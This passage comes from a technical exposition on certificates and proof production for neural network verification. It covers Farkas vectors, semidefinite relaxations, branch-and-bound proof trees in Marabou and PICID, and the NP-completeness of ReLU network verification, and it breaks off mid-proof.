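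An optimiser's floating-point output seldom makes λ·A exactly zero, so a program has to replace the output with nearby fractions that satisfy the equality. The form with limits on every variable tolerates rounding error better because it has no equality to satisfy. Multiplying a Farkas vector by a positive number leaves it valid, so the program can then scale the fractions to whole numbers with no common factor. For a certificate of a bound, it must also scale the claim by the same number.

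Exactness also matters when a bound is tight. The relaxation of the small network contains a point where y is exactly 3, so a Farkas vector can refute y ≥ 3.0001 but not y ≥ 3. The multipliers of the direct proof still establish that y ≤ 3. For a similar two-ReLU example, Gokavarapu gives a direct certificate that the hidden units sum to at most 1/2 and a Farkas vector that refutes only a sum of 7/12 or more.

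If linear constraints on d variables have no common solution, some Farkas vector has at most d + 1 non-zero multipliers, however many constraints the relaxation contains. With one variable, for instance, two constraints are enough, such as x ≤ 1 and x ≥ 2.

We can show this by scaling the multipliers so that they add up to 1. A valid list must then satisfy d + 1 equations, one for each variable that must cancel and one for the total. Minimising λ·b over the non-negative lists that satisfy these equations is a linear program with an optimal solution at a corner of its feasible region. A corner has at most d + 1 non-zero entries. Since some Farkas vector exists, the minimum is negative, so the optimal corner is also a Farkas vector.

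The relaxation of the small network has four variables and eleven constraints: four limits on the inputs, three sides for each triangle, and the forbidden output. The theorem allows five non-zero multipliers, and the proof above used four. For realistic networks, the saving is smaller than it sounds because d counts the hidden units as well as the inputs, and the theorem does not limit the number of digits in each fraction. The theorem is useful in practice because a verifier can add thousands of extra constraints, such as cutting planes, without lengthening the list of non-zero multipliers for each contradiction.

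### Semidefinite certificates

Semidefinite programming extends linear programming to products of variables. Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Semidefinite relaxations for certifying robustness to adversarial examples*, start from the fact that h = ReLU(z) is equivalent to three conditions:

h ≥ 0, h ≥ z, h·(h − z) = 0

The equation forces h to be either 0 or z, and the inequalities then require it to be the larger of the two. Limits on the inputs are also written as quadratic constraints, such as x1² ≤ 1. These constraints are all exact. The relaxation treats every product, including h1·h2, as a separate unknown in a matrix, and requires only that the matrix be positive semidefinite, meaning it has no negative eigenvalue. (An eigenvalue is the factor by which a matrix stretches a vector that it leaves on the same line.) A matrix of actual products always meets this condition,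 so the relaxation includes every actual behaviour of the network.

A certificate again consists of multipliers, but what remains after combining the constraints no longer has to vanish. It has to be a quadratic expression that is never negative. For "y is at most 2.5", use a multiplier of 1 for x1² ≤ 1, 1/2 for x2² ≤ 1, and 1 for each ReLU equation. Then

2.5 − y = (1 − x1²) + (1 − x2²)/2 − h1·(h1 − z1) − h2·(h2 − z2) + R

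where

R = (x1 − y/2)² + (1 − y/2)² + (h1 − h2 − x2)²/2

Anyone can confirm this by substituting z1 = x1 + x2, z2 = x1 − x2 and y = h1 + h2 and multiplying out. For allowed inputs, the terms with x1² and x2² are nonnegative, the ReLU terms are zero, and R is a sum of squares. So y is at most 2.5, a bound that no combination of the triangles could prove.

The squares are hard to spot by eye in a larger network, so the checker uses a matrix. Any quadratic expression corresponds to a symmetric matrix with one row for each variable and one for the constant, and the expression is a sum of squares exactly when this matrix has no negative eigenvalue. The checker builds the matrix from the multipliers and can test this condition exactly, using a symmetric version of Gaussian elimination with fractions. When the matrix has few zeros, the work grows with the cube of the number of rows, which is much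 more than the single pass needed to check a Farkas vector.

Raghunathan and colleagues compared the two relaxations on the small network's hidden layer. For a single ReLU, the triangle is tighter. For both units together, the triangles let each vary independently, while the semidefinite relaxation links them and so gives a lower maximum for h1 + h2. With the best multipliers, the semidefinite relaxation proves y ≤ 1 + √2, about 2.41, which is still above the true maximum of 2.

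The remaining gap exists because the relaxation constrains only averages. For example, it admits an equal mixture of two impossible behaviours, both with x1 = 1. The first has x2 = 1, h1 ≈ 1.71 and h2 ≈ 0.71. The second has x2 = −1 and the values of h1 and h2 swapped. The product h1·(h1 − z1), which should be zero, is −0.5 in the first and +0.5 in the second, so it averages to zero, as does the corresponding product for h2. The mixture has y ≈ 2.41.

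General-purpose semidefinite solvers quickly become impractical as networks grow. Dathathri, Dvijotham and colleagues (2020), in *Enabling certification of verification-agnostic networks via memory-efficient semidefinite programming*, report that the usual solvers need memory proportional to the fourth power of the number of neurons. Their own solver works only on the dual problem, so it can stop as soon as the bound is good enough. Its memory use grows linearly with the number of neurons, and each step takes a fixed number of passes through the network.

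Such a solver rarely returns a matrix with no negative eigenvalues, so Dathathri and colleagues correct the bound afterward. Suppose the smallest eigenvalue is −δ. The leftover expression is then at least −δ times the sum of the squares of all the values, including the constant 1. If every value has been scaled to lie between −1 and 1, that sum is at most the number of rows in the matrix, so loosening the bound by δ times the number of rows makes it valid. In a network with 10,000 neurons, an eigenvalue of −0.001 loosens the bound by about 10, so the solver still has to bring the smallest eigenvalue close to zero. Fast iterative methods tend to approach the smallest eigenvalue from above and can underestimate how negative it is, so a strict independent checker needs a guaranteed lower limit on it.

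Dathathri and colleagues tested the method on convolutional networks trained to resist attacks but not to be easy to verify. On MNIST digits, with changes of up to 0.1 per pixel, it proved robustness for 88% of test images, compared with 1% for linear programming. On CIFAR-10 photographs, with changes of up to 2/255, the figures were 40% and 6%. Linear programming therefore failed on most MNIST images because of its relaxation, not because the networks lacked robustness.

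### Certificates of optimality

A certificate of a bound proves that the output never exceeds some number. A certificate of optimality also proves that no smaller bound holds, which requires a point that reaches the bound as well as multipliers. For the triangle relaxation of the small network, the multipliers prove y ≤ 3 and the relaxed point with h1 = h2 = 1.5 reaches 3, so the relaxation's maximum is exactly 3. The network's own maximum is exactly 2, because the previous section proved y ≤ 2 and the input (1, 0) reaches that bound.

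Someone who wants to know that y is at most 3.5 needs only the bound. Knowing that the bound is optimal helps the person running the verifier, who can then stop optimising the same relaxation. Optimality is essential when a solver works on the primal, because the value it returns isn't a bound without a proof that no better value exists.

Zhang, Papalia and colleagues (2026), in *(DNN)^2*, address this problem with a relaxation tighter than the semidefinite one. They split each weighted sum z into a positive part h and a negative part h − z, both non-negative, and add a non-negative variable for the distance to each input limit, such as 1 + x2. Products of non-negative numbers are non-negative, so they require every entry in the matrix to be non-negative and the matrix to be positive semidefinite. Such a matrix is called doubly non-negative. The extra condition excludes the mixture described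 above, because its average product of h1 − z1 and 1 + x2 is about −0.29. In their plot of both relaxations for the small network's hidden layer, the doubly non-negative region is strictly smaller.

To save memory, they replace the matrix with the product of a two-column matrix Y and its transpose, which is automatically positive semidefinite and has far fewer unknowns. This makes the problem non-convex, so an optimiser can settle on a local optimum that is not global. Because they state the task as finding the lowest output, a local minimum may lie above the relaxation's true minimum and give a lower bound that is too high.

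The test looks for multipliers for the constraints at a point Y, and builds a matrix S from the objective and the constraints weighted by those multipliers. The multipliers must have the right signs, must be zero for constraints that Y satisfies strictly, and must make S·Y = 0. If S also has no negative eigenvalue, Y gives a global minimum of the relaxation, because the eigenvalue condition ensures that the multipliers give a valid lower bound and the other conditions make that bound equal to the value at Y.

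For the older semidefinite relaxation, the multipliers returned by the optimiser are enough. *Tight Certification of Adversarially Trained Neural Networks via Nonconvex Low-Rank Semidefinite Relaxations* (2022) proves that, under a mild condition, the multipliers of a local minimum certify global optimality if the minimum is global, and otherwise give a direction for improving the solution. The condition is that the active constraints are linearly independent, which makes the multipliers unique. It fails for the doubly non-negative relaxation, where many entries of the matrix are zero at once. Many lists of multipliers then fit the same point, and the optimiser may return one that certifies nothing even though the point is optimal.

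Zhang and colleagues therefore search the whole family for the list that makes the smallest eigenvalue of S as large as possible. If this eigenvalue is zero or more, the point is a global optimum. If it is negative and the relaxation meets a standard regularity condition, the point is not a global optimum. In practice, they allow small errors in the conditions because optimisers meet them only approximately, so a passed test is a numerical result rather than an exact proof.

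The experiments used small networks with random weights. On 100 networks with two inputs, ten hidden units and one output, the two-column method found the relaxation's global optimum 95% of the time, and the test recognised each of these optima. Across wider and deeper variants, the method's success rate ranged from 84% to 100%. The test never certified a point that was not optimal, but in 0.075% of queries it timed out on a point whose value was correct. Because the test certifies only the relaxation's optimum, a separate exact solver checked whether this was also the network's true minimum, and it was in all but two instances.

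Solving the two-column problem scaled much better than solving the full relaxation, which ran out of memory on the largest toy network in the timing comparison. But finding the multipliers for the certificate still means solving a semidefinite program of the same dimension as the full relaxation, and Zhang and colleagues leave a faster version to future work. They also leave open whether the relaxation is exact as often for larger, trained networks.

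## Proof trees for complete verification

The triangle relaxation of the small network has a maximum of 3, so no list of multipliers can prove from it that y is at most 2.5. A verifier can prove a tighter bound by splitting the problem into two cases on one ReLU, because that ReLU is linear in each case and needs no relaxation. Once the verifier has split on every unstable ReLU, only linear constraints remain in each case, and linear programming can decide whether they have a solution. Splitting is therefore a complete method, although the number of cases can grow exponentially with the number of ReLUs.

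### Branch and bound

Verifiers try to split as little as possible. The usual procedure, branch and bound, treats the original problem and every later piece of it in the same way:

1. The verifier computes bounds for the piece, or solves its linear relaxation.
2. If the result rules out a violation, the piece is finished.
3. Otherwise the relaxation contains a point that looks like a counterexample, and the verifier tests it on the real network. If the violation is real, the property is false and the search stops.
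4. If the violation is spurious, meaning that only the relaxation allows it, the verifier splits on another ReLU and returns to step 1 with each half.

The property holds if every piece finishes at step 2. *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation* (2026) explains that verifiers tighten the bounds again after each split to limit the growth of the search tree. Fixing one ReLU narrows the range of values elsewhere in the network, which can make other ReLUs stable and remove the need to split them.

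The order in which the verifier visits the pieces matters mainly when the property is false. *Efficient Neural Network Verification via Order Leading Exploration of Branch-and-Bound Trees* (Zhang, Bandara and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which the relaxation's bound falls short of proving the property by 1.8 in one half and by 2 in the other. Starting with the worse half leads to a counterexample two visits sooner. On 690 problems with image classifiers, the paper's method was up to 80 times faster than existing ones, and it helped most where the property was false. If the property is true, the verifier has to finish every piece regardless of order, and a certificate has to account for all of them.

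A verifier can also split the input region. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026) describes how α,β-CROWN cuts a box of inputs into smaller boxes and computes linear bounds for each, processing tens of thousands of boxes at once on a graphics processor. The bounds tighten as the boxes shrink.

We can prove that y is at most 2.5 in the small network by splitting the input square into three boxes. For x1 in [−1, 0], both weighted sums lie in [−2, 1], and adding the two upper lines gives y ≤ (2·x1 + 4)/3, which is at most 4/3. The other half, with x1 in [0, 1], gives a bound of 8/3, which is above 2.5, so we split it at x2 = 0. When x1 and x2 both lie in [0, 1], h1 is always active, and the bounds give y ≤ 1.5·x1 + 0.5·x2 + 0.5, which is at most 2.5. The last box gives the same bound by symmetry. A checker for this proof would confirm that the three boxes cover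 the input square and check the bounds on each one.

### A tree for the small network

A proof tree is a certificate whose branches are case splits and whose leaves each contain a proof of contradiction. It has the same shape as the verifier's search. Isac and colleagues proposed this design in 2022, using a Farkas vector as the proof at each leaf.

Isac, Refaeli and colleagues (2025), in *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification*, use an encoding that makes each split a simple change of limits. Every ReLU gets an extra variable a for the gap between its output and its input, which is never negative. For the small network, the equations are

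1. x1 + x2 − z1 = 0
2. x1 − x2 − z2 = 0
3. h1 + h2 − y = 0
4. h1 − z1 − a1 = 0
5. h2 − z2 − a2 = 0

As before, x1 and x2 lie in [−1, 1], and h1 and h2 lie in [0, 2]. A counterexample to "y is at most 2.5" would have y ≥ 2.5. Assuming a ReLU is active adds the bounds z ≥ 0 and a ≤ 0, and assuming it is inactive adds z ≤ 0 and h ≤ 0.

The verifier splits on h1 first. If h1 is inactive, y equals h2, which is at most 2, so that half is finished. If h1 is active, even the triangle for h2 is too loose, since at x1 = x2 = 1 it allows h1 = 2, h2 = 1 and y = 3. The verifier therefore splits that half again on h2, which gives three leaves:

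| Leaf | Multipliers | Combined row | Largest value |
|---|---|---|---|
| h1 inactive | (0, 0, 1, 0, 0) | h1 + h2 − y | 0 + 2 − 2.5 = −0.5 |
| h1 active, h2 inactive | (0, 0, 1, 0, 0) | h1 + h2 − y | 2 + 0 − 2.5 = −0.5 |
| both active | (1, 1, 1, −1, −1) | 2·x1 + a1 + a2 − y | 2 + 0 + 0 − 2.5 = −0.5 |

In terms of the inputs, x1 + x2 is negative in the first leaf and positive in the other two, while x1 − x2 is negative in the second leaf and positive in the third.

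Suppose a counterexample existed. At every split, its value of z is at most zero or at least zero, so it satisfies the limits of at least one branch, or both if z is exactly zero. Following those branches down leads to a leaf whose constraints the counterexample satisfies, but the Farkas vector there shows that no point satisfies them. So no counterexample exists. The proof by cases at the start considered four combinations of active and inactive ReLUs, while the tree has three leaves because the first one covers both states of h2. In larger networks, stopping early can avoid a huge number of cases.

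### Lemmas

The first leaf relies on the limit h2 ≤ 2. Suppose the query had given only a loose limit, h2 ≤ 10. Equation 2 still gives z2 = x1 − x2, which is at most 2. But by equation 5, h2 = z2 + a2, and a2 can be large as long as the verifier hasn't decided whether the ReLU is active. Deriving h2 ≤ 2 from z2 ≤ 2 therefore requires the shape of the ReLU as well as the equations and limits.

The certificate records such a step as a lemma. A lemma contains the limit it starts from, a vector that proves this limit from the equations, the name of a rule, and the new limit that the rule gives. For h = ReLU(z), Isac and colleagues supported five rules:

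- If z ≤ u and u is positive, then h ≤ u.
- If z ≤ u and u is zero or negative, then h ≤ 0.
- If h ≤ u, then z ≤ u.
- If z ≥ l and l is positive, then h ≥ l.
- If h ≥ l and l is positive, then z ≥ l.

The checker needs this list of rules in advance and rejects a lemma that cites any other rule. If a verifier uses a cleverer deduction, it has to express that deduction through these rules, or someone has to add a new rule to the checker.

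A lemma holds at the node where the verifier found it and at every node below. The vectors that justify ordinary limits also remain valid below their node. A split can only tighten limits, so a combination of equations that proves a limit above the split proves one at least as tight below it. The verifier can therefore reuse its earlier lemmas and vectors in both branches.

### What the checker tests

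The checker walks through the tree from the root, keeping a list of the limits that apply at its current position. It makes these tests:

- At the root, it confirms that the equations, limits and ReLUs match the query.
- At each split, it confirms that the branches are the two cases of a ReLU that occurs in the query, with the correct limits for each. Without this test, a tree could leave out the branch that contains the counterexample.
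- For each lemma, it confirms that the vector proves the starting limit and that the named rule gives the new one.
- At each leaf, it tests the Farkas vector against the current limits.

All of these are local checks. The checker never chooses which ReLU to split on and never solves a linear program.

### The first proof-producing verifier

Isac and colleagues added proof trees to Marabou, which already combined the simplex algorithm with case splits. They ran it on 45 ACAS Xu collision-avoidance networks with four properties each. Marabou returned UNSAT on 113 of the 180 queries, and the certificates for these had over 1.46 million leaves, or about 13,000 per query. Producing the proofs increased the running time by 5.7% on average. Checking them usually took much less time than solving the queries.

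The checker rejected 77 leaves. Marabou uses floating-point arithmetic, and rounding errors can make a vector invalid even when the leaf is contradictory. Isac and colleagues passed the 77 leaves to cvc5, an SMT solver with more reliable arithmetic, which took under 20 seconds per leaf to confirm that all of them were UNSAT. SMT solvers are very slow on whole networks, but Marabou's splits remove most of the difficulty before it reaches a leaf.

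All the leaves passed for 97 of the 113 queries. The other 16 results rest partly on cvc5, so cvc5 is part of their trusted base unless it also supplies proofs, which someone could insert into the tree. The rejections also showed exactly where Marabou had made numerical errors.

Two parts of Marabou did not produce proofs. Isac and colleagues switched off the bound-tightening methods that could not yet produce them, so the 5.7% overhead doesn't include any slowdown from doing without those methods. They kept the preprocessing stage, which simplifies the query before proof production starts. The certificate is about the simplified query, so an error in the simplification could give a valid proof of the wrong statement.

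The checker was an ordinary program inside Marabou, as Cordeiro and colleagues note, and nobody had proved it sound. Desmartin and colleagues later built a verified checker in the proof assistant Imandra.

### Removing unused lemmas

Marabou records each lemma as soon as it finds it, so its proofs can include lemmas that no leaf needs. In 2025, Isac and colleagues used the ACAS Xu benchmark again, with a 16 GB memory limit, and the original method ran out of memory on 57 of the 180 queries. For the queries that every method in the comparison solved, its proofs contained about 302,000 vectors on average, counting both leaves and lemmas.

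Their remedy works backwards from each leaf as soon as Marabou has refuted it:

1. Combine the equations using the leaf's multipliers.
2. For each variable with a positive coefficient in the result, find out where its upper limit came from. For each variable with a negative coefficient, do the same for its lower limit. The limit came from the query, a split or a lemma.
3. Mark every lemma found this way as needed.
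4. Repeat the process for the vector inside each marked lemma, looking only at lemmas that Marabou recorded earlier. This restriction rules out circular arguments.
5. When the search has finished with a node and everything below it, delete the node's unmarked lemmas.

In the small network, suppose again that the query gives only the limits h1 ≤ 10 and h2 ≤ 10, and that Marabou has recorded the lemmas h1 ≤ 2 and h2 ≤ 2. The tree above uses both lemmas. The second leaf could instead have the multipliers (1, 0, 1, −1, 0), which give the row x1 + x2 + a1 + h2 − y. This row doesn't involve h1, and its largest value is 1 + 1 + 0 + 0 − 2.5 = −0.5. With these multipliers, no leaf needs the lemma h1 ≤ 2, and the analysis deletes it.

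Isac and colleagues can often remove more, because many contradictions still hold with looser bounds. The largest value in the first leaf is −0.5. If the query had given h2 ≤ 2.4 instead of h2 ≤ 10, the proof could drop the lemma and use that original limit, since 0 + 2.4 − 2.5 is still negative. The program calculates how much each lemma contributes to the contradiction and discards the lemmas with the smallest contributions first, as long as the total stays negative. For a single vector, this order removes as many dependencies as possible.

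The method doesn't guarantee the smallest tree, because lemmas depend on one another and several leaves can share a lemma. The program therefore ignores lemmas that another part of the proof already needs, since dropping them from one vector wouldn't make the proof smaller. A second version starts with the lemmas that depend on the most others, because discarding one of those can make many others unnecessary.

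This second version made proofs 37% to 82% smaller on average across six benchmarks and cut average checking time by about 30% to 88%. On most benchmarks it added 7% to 20% to verification time. Most of the reduction came from the dependency analysis, before the method tried to exploit any slack.

The effect on memory was mostly good. On ACAS Xu, the number of queries that ran out of memory fell from 57 to 20, and the number proved UNSAT rose from 82 to 96. With the dependency analysis alone, no queries ran out of memory and 107 were proved UNSAT. Some of the queries that no longer ran out of memory timed out instead, and timeouts rose from none to between 20 and 29, depending on the version. The same happened on SafeNLP, a benchmark of small text classifiers. On MaxLeaky, a wine classifier with several types of activation function, memory failures rose slightly, from one query to between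 three and five, because the extra bookkeeping also takes up memory.

### The cost of checking

Checking one Farkas vector takes about as much computation as running the network once, but a proof tree contains thousands of these vectors. Measurements by Isac and colleagues let us compare checking with solving. The table gives averages before and after minimisation, using the second version of their method.

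| Benchmark | Vectors per proof | Verification (seconds) | Checking (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 302,021 → 53,145 | 266 → 288 | 66.4 → 8.2 |
| CERSYVE | 163,592 → 51,493 | 87 → 105 | 13.8 → 2.8 |
| CORA | 49,202 → 11,550 | 1,278 → 1,406 | 1,633 → 365 |
| MaxLeaky | 55,343 → 34,847 | 61 → 60 | 2.7 → 1.9 |
| Robotics | 25,550 → 8,027 | 0.55 → 0.59 | 0.32 → 0.11 |
| SafeNLP | 55,067 → 10,063 | 14.7 → 15.9 | 5.9 → 1.0 |

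On CORA, a benchmark of digit-classifier robustness, checking a proof originally took longer than finding it. The reported verification times generally include queries with a counterexample, which the checking times leave out. This difference matters a great deal for the robotics benchmark, where about 90% of the queries had counterexamples. It doesn't seem to explain the CORA result, because all 104 queries compared there were UNSAT.

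Network size helps explain the checking times. The CORA network has seven layers of 250 ReLUs and, with 784 inputs, more than half a million weights, while an ACAS Xu network has six layers of 50 ReLUs and about 13,000 weights. The CORA proofs had only a sixth as many vectors as the ACAS Xu proofs, but each vector could involve far more arithmetic. The number of vectors is therefore a poor predictor of checking time when networks differ in size.

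After minimisation, checking took about a quarter as long as verification on CORA and about 3% as long on ACAS Xu. So checking can be fast, but only if the verifier keeps the proof short. The averages leave out every query that at least one version failed to solve, including those on which the original method ran out of memory. We don't know how well minimisation works on the proofs where it matters most.

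### Proofs about a smaller network

Another way to shorten a proof is to prove the property for a smaller network. In *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks*, Elboher, Isac and colleagues (2025) propose a certificate that combines a proof tree for the smaller network with a proof that, for each input, the smaller network's possible outputs include the original network's output. So if the smaller network has no forbidden outputs, neither does the original.

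Suppose the small network had a third hidden unit, with values between 0 and 2 and an output weight of 0.1. We can delete that unit if we replace its contribution to the output with e, which can be any number in [0, 0.2]. The smaller network then has y = h1 + h2 + e. The three-leaf tree still works, because each leaf had 0.5 to spare and now has 0.3.

The method that Elboher and colleagues formalise comes from CORA, a verification toolbox with the same name as the benchmark above. The method groups hidden units with similar intervals, deletes them, and adds an interval to the next layer's constants to compensate for the deletion. The proof that this is safe proceeds layer by layer. The checker confirms that the remaining weights are copied correctly from the original network and recomputes the added intervals. This check doesn't depend on how CORA chose which units to delete.

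Marabou can produce the other part of the proof once an interval in the query, such as [0, 0.2], is rewritten as either a pair of inequalities or an extra input with those bounds.

Deleting a unit loses the connection between its value and the inputs, so the smaller network may violate a property that the original satisfies. For example, if we deleted h2 from the small network, the output would be h1 plus any value in [0, 2], so it could reach 4. When the verifier finds such a spurious counterexample, it restores some of the deleted detail and tries again. It produces the two proofs only once it has a smaller network on which the property holds, so the failed attempts add nothing to the certificate.

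Elboher and colleagues expect shorter proofs because the network is smaller than the original. They describe the work as in progress and had not yet implemented or evaluated the method, so it is unknown how much shorter the proofs would be, if at all. If the added intervals are wide, the smaller network may need more splits than the original.

### Learning clauses from proofs

A proof tree can repeat the same reasoning many times. Suppose a leaf lies below 20 splits, but its contradiction uses limits from only three of them. The same contradiction holds for all 131,072 ways of fixing the other 17 ReLUs, and a simple search may prove it separately in different parts of the tree.

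SAT solvers avoid this by clause learning. When they reach a contradiction, they identify the decisions that caused it and record a clause ruling out that combination for the rest of the search. Isac and colleagues suggested in 2022 that Farkas vectors could provide such clauses for neural networks, and *PICID* implements this idea.

PICID builds clauses with the same backward analysis that removes unused lemmas. The analysis starts with the row at a refuted leaf and traces each limit to its source. When a limit comes from a split, PICID adds the opposite case of that ReLU to the clause. Fewer lemmas generally mean fewer splits to trace, so minimising the proof tends to shorten the clauses, and a shorter clause rules out more of the search.

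For the small network, let p stand for "h1 is active" and q for "h2 is active". With the vectors in the table of leaves, and the limits h1 ≤ 2 and h2 ≤ 2 holding for the whole query, each leaf gives a clause:

- The first leaf uses the split limit h1 ≤ 0, so any counterexample must satisfy p.
- The second uses only the split limit h2 ≤ 0, so any counterexample must satisfy q, whether or not h1 is active.
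- The third uses a1 ≤ 0 and a2 ≤ 0, which gives "not p or not q".

No assignment satisfies all three clauses, so the property holds. This last step is ordinary SAT reasoning, which a SAT solver can log in the LRAT format described earlier. The alternative vector for the second leaf would have saved a lemma, but it would also have used the split limit a1 ≤ 0, so its clause would have been the weaker "not p or q". The choice of vector thus affects both how long the proof is and how useful the learned clause is to the verifier. Isac and colleagues kept the vectors fixed when minimising proofs and left changing them to future work.

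Zhou and colleagues infer cutting planes, which are clauses of this kind written as inequalities, from finished parts of the search. Their verifier adds them to the relaxation, where they can tighten every later bound. PICID learns each clause together with a proof of it, and gives the clauses to CaDiCaL, a SAT solver that helps decide which cases remain.

### Proof formats

The SMT format that PICID uses for its certificates is called Alethe. As in an LRAT log, steps cite earlier ones and the last step derives the empty clause, but each step also names the rule it applies. The format's rule for linear arithmetic needs a multiplier for every limit as well as for every equation, while Marabou's vectors cover only the equations. PICID fills in the rest from the combined row. For the first leaf of the small network, it would add the limits like this:

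(h1 + h2 − y) + (0 − h1) + (2 − h2) + (y − 2.5) = −0.5

The first bracket is zero and the others cannot be negative, yet all the brackets add up to −0.5. PICID does this conversion in exact arithmetic, although the rest of its linear reasoning uses floating-point numbers.

PICID's evaluation used the checker Carcara, which also calculates exactly and has much less code than PICID. Nobody has formally verified Carcara, but other tools can translate Alethe proofs into proofs for the proof assistant Isabelle.

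Some Alethe proofs contain gaps. Marabou tests each vector before writing it down, and if the test fails, PICID marks the step as a "hole", leaving the clause for another solver to prove. A proof with holes establishes the property only if every hole is filled. *PICID* reports that over 99% of its proofs passed their checks. In one query the verifier returned an unsound result, and the proof showed which steps might have caused the error. As with Marabou, the certificate does not cover preprocessing.

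NeuralSAT, another proof-producing verifier, runs faster because it uses incomplete bounding methods, which are harder to prove correct step by step. Its proofs are shorter and less detailed, which leaves more work for the checker, and they use their own format. NeuralSAT's checker uses floating-point arithmetic, so rounding errors can affect the check as well as the search. PICID's developers were able to generate NeuralSAT proofs for only one of their benchmarks, so the comparison provides limited evidence about the two designs.

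The leaves of a proof tree can use evidence other than Farkas vectors. A verifier such as α,β-CROWN, which finishes most pieces by computing linear bounds, could record the slopes it chose for each leaf, and the checker could recompute the bounds from them. The rules for the splits would stay the same, but each leaf would need a full bound calculation instead of one combination of equations. Whether such a certificate was practical would depend on how much work it took to write and check all the leaves, since the verifier can have tens of thousands of pieces in progress at once.

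## Why the worst case is hard to find and its absence hard to certify

The number of leaves in a proof tree can grow exponentially with the number of ReLUs. Complexity theory gives good reason to think that no verifier or certificate format can avoid this growth for every network, but it doesn't rule out avoiding it for many of the networks that people actually build.

### Minimising the margin

*Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (Bunel, Lu and colleagues, 2020) puts every property into the same form by adding layers to the network so that it outputs a single number, the margin, which is positive when the original output is allowed and negative when it is forbidden. For the property "y is at most 2.5", the margin is 2.5 − y. When a property combines several conditions, the margin is the smallest of their separate margins if all must hold, and the largest if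 one is enough.

The worst case is then the input with the lowest margin, and finding it is a global minimisation problem. Verification needs only the sign of the minimum, but the value also measures how close the property is to failing.

The margin at any input is an upper limit on the lowest margin. In the small network, the input (0.5, 0.2) gives y = 1 and a margin of 1.5, so the lowest margin is at most 1.5. An attack tightens this limit by moving to inputs with smaller margins, and at (1, 0) it finds a margin of 0.5. Relaxations give a lower limit. The triangle relaxation proves y ≤ 3, so the lowest margin is at least −0.5.

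The lowest margin lies between −0.5 and 0.5, so the property is still undecided. Zhou and colleagues label such a result "unknown". Either the attack has missed a worse input, or the relaxation is too loose, or both, and we can't tell which from the size of the gap. In the small network, the whole gap comes from the loose relaxation, since 0.5 is the true minimum. In the networks described earlier, the attacks missed the planted counterexamples.

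Attacks can fail even on very simple functions. Bunel and colleagues point out that gradient descent does not show whether the point where it stops is a global minimum. Suppose an attack on the small network starts at x1 = −0.5 and x2 = 0. Neither hidden unit is active there, so y is 0 and stays at 0 under small changes to the input. The gradient is therefore zero and the attack never moves, although the worst case is on the other side of the square. Restarting from a random point helps here, because the flat region covers only a quarter of the square. In a network with hundreds of inputs, the starting points that lead to the worst case may be a tiny fraction of the allowed inputs.

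Difficulty also depends on how close the claimed bound is to the true maximum. Intervals prove the claim "y is at most b" when b is at least 4, and triangles prove it when b is at least 3. An attack disproves it for any b below 2. Only claims with b at least 2 but below 3 need a stronger proof method. In local robustness, Bunel and colleagues found that difficulty depends on the size of the allowed change, ε, as well as on the size of the network. Few ReLUs are unstable when ε is tiny, and counterexamples are usually plentiful when it is large.

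### Counting activation patterns

One way to find the exact minimum is to consider each activation pattern separately. An activation pattern specifies whether each ReLU in the network is active or inactive. Fixing a pattern amounts to splitting on every ReLU, so a linear program can find the lowest margin for that pattern.

A network with n ReLUs has 2^n conceivable patterns. For the 300 ReLUs of a collision-avoidance network, that is about 2 × 10^90. Most of these patterns never occur, however. With two inputs and one hidden layer, each ReLU switches between active and inactive along a straight line, and n lines divide a plane into at most

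1 + n + n(n − 1)/2

pieces. The small network has two lines and four pieces, so all its patterns occur. With ten ReLUs, at most 56 of the 1,024 patterns can.

With d inputs, the lines become hyperplanes, and for a fixed d the number of pieces grows roughly like n to the power d. Trying every pattern is therefore feasible for a network with one hidden layer and very few inputs, but not for one that takes a 784-pixel image. If each of n inputs feeds its own ReLU and can be positive or negative, all 2^n patterns occur.

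Later layers can cut each piece again. In a collision-avoidance network with five inputs, each of the six layers of 50 ReLUs can divide an existing piece into at most 2,369,936 smaller ones, so the whole network has at most about 2 × 10^38 pieces. That is far fewer than 2^300 but still far too many to enumerate. Marabou needed only about 13,000 leaves per query because one leaf can rule out an enormous number of patterns at once.

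### From a formula to a network

A yes-or-no problem is in the class NP if every "yes" has short evidence that a program can check quickly. Here "short" and "quickly" mean that the length and the time grow no faster than some polynomial in the size of the problem. A problem in NP is NP-complete if every other problem in NP can be translated into it quickly. A fast algorithm for one NP-complete problem would therefore give fast algorithms for all of NP, and most researchers believe no such algorithm exists.

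Deciding whether a ReLU network has a counterexample is NP-complete. Katz, Barrett and colleagues published a proof in 2017, in the paper that introduced the verifier Reluplex, and Sälzer and Lange repaired flaws in it in 2021. Isac and colleagues note that the problem is NP-complete even for properties that only set lower and upper limits on the network's inputs and outputs.

To show that the problem is in NP, we need short evidence that a counterexample exists. A counterexample is a list of real numbers, which might need infinitely many digits, but if one exists, there is also one made of reasonably short fractions, which can serve as the evidence. This is because, once we fix the activation pattern, a counterexample is any solution to a system of linear inequalities, and a solvable system with rational coefficients always has a solution of this form.

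The other half of the proof translates a known NP-complete problem, usually 3-SAT, into a network. 3-SAT is the problem that SAT solvers handle, restricted to clauses with three variables each. SAT ReLU, a benchmark that Edoardo Manino designed and Ladner and colleagues describe, makes such a translation. For a formula with v variables and c clauses, it builds a network with v inputs between 0 and 1, a single hidden layer of c + 2v ReLUs, and two outputs. One output evaluates the clauses, and the other tests whether every input is exactly 0 or 1.

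Here is one way to choose the weights. The clause "p or q or not r" is false only when p = 0, q = 0 and r = 1. A single ReLU detects this:

ReLU(1 − p − q − (1 − r)) = ReLU(r − p − q)

This unit equals 1 at that assignment and 0 at the other seven. With one such unit for each clause, the units sum to the number of false clauses.

The inputs can also take values between 0 and 1, which would ruin the translation if nothing prevented it. Setting every variable to 1/2 makes every clause unit zero, whatever the formula. The remaining 2v ReLUs deal with this. For each variable, two of them compute

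t(p) = ReLU(p) − ReLU(2p − 1)

which is the distance from p to the nearer of 0 and 1. It is 0 at both ends and 1/2 in the middle.

SAT ReLU keeps the two tests as separate outputs, but we can simply add them. Let m be the sum of all the clause units and all the distances t. If some assignment satisfies the formula, m is 0 there. If none does, m is at least 1 everywhere, which we can show as follows:

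1. Take any input and round each variable to the nearer of 0 and 1. The rounded assignment makes some clause false.
2. Each of that clause's three literals ("p", "q" and "not r" in the example) is 0 after rounding, so before rounding it equals its variable's distance t.
3. The clause's unit is therefore at least 1 minus those three distances.
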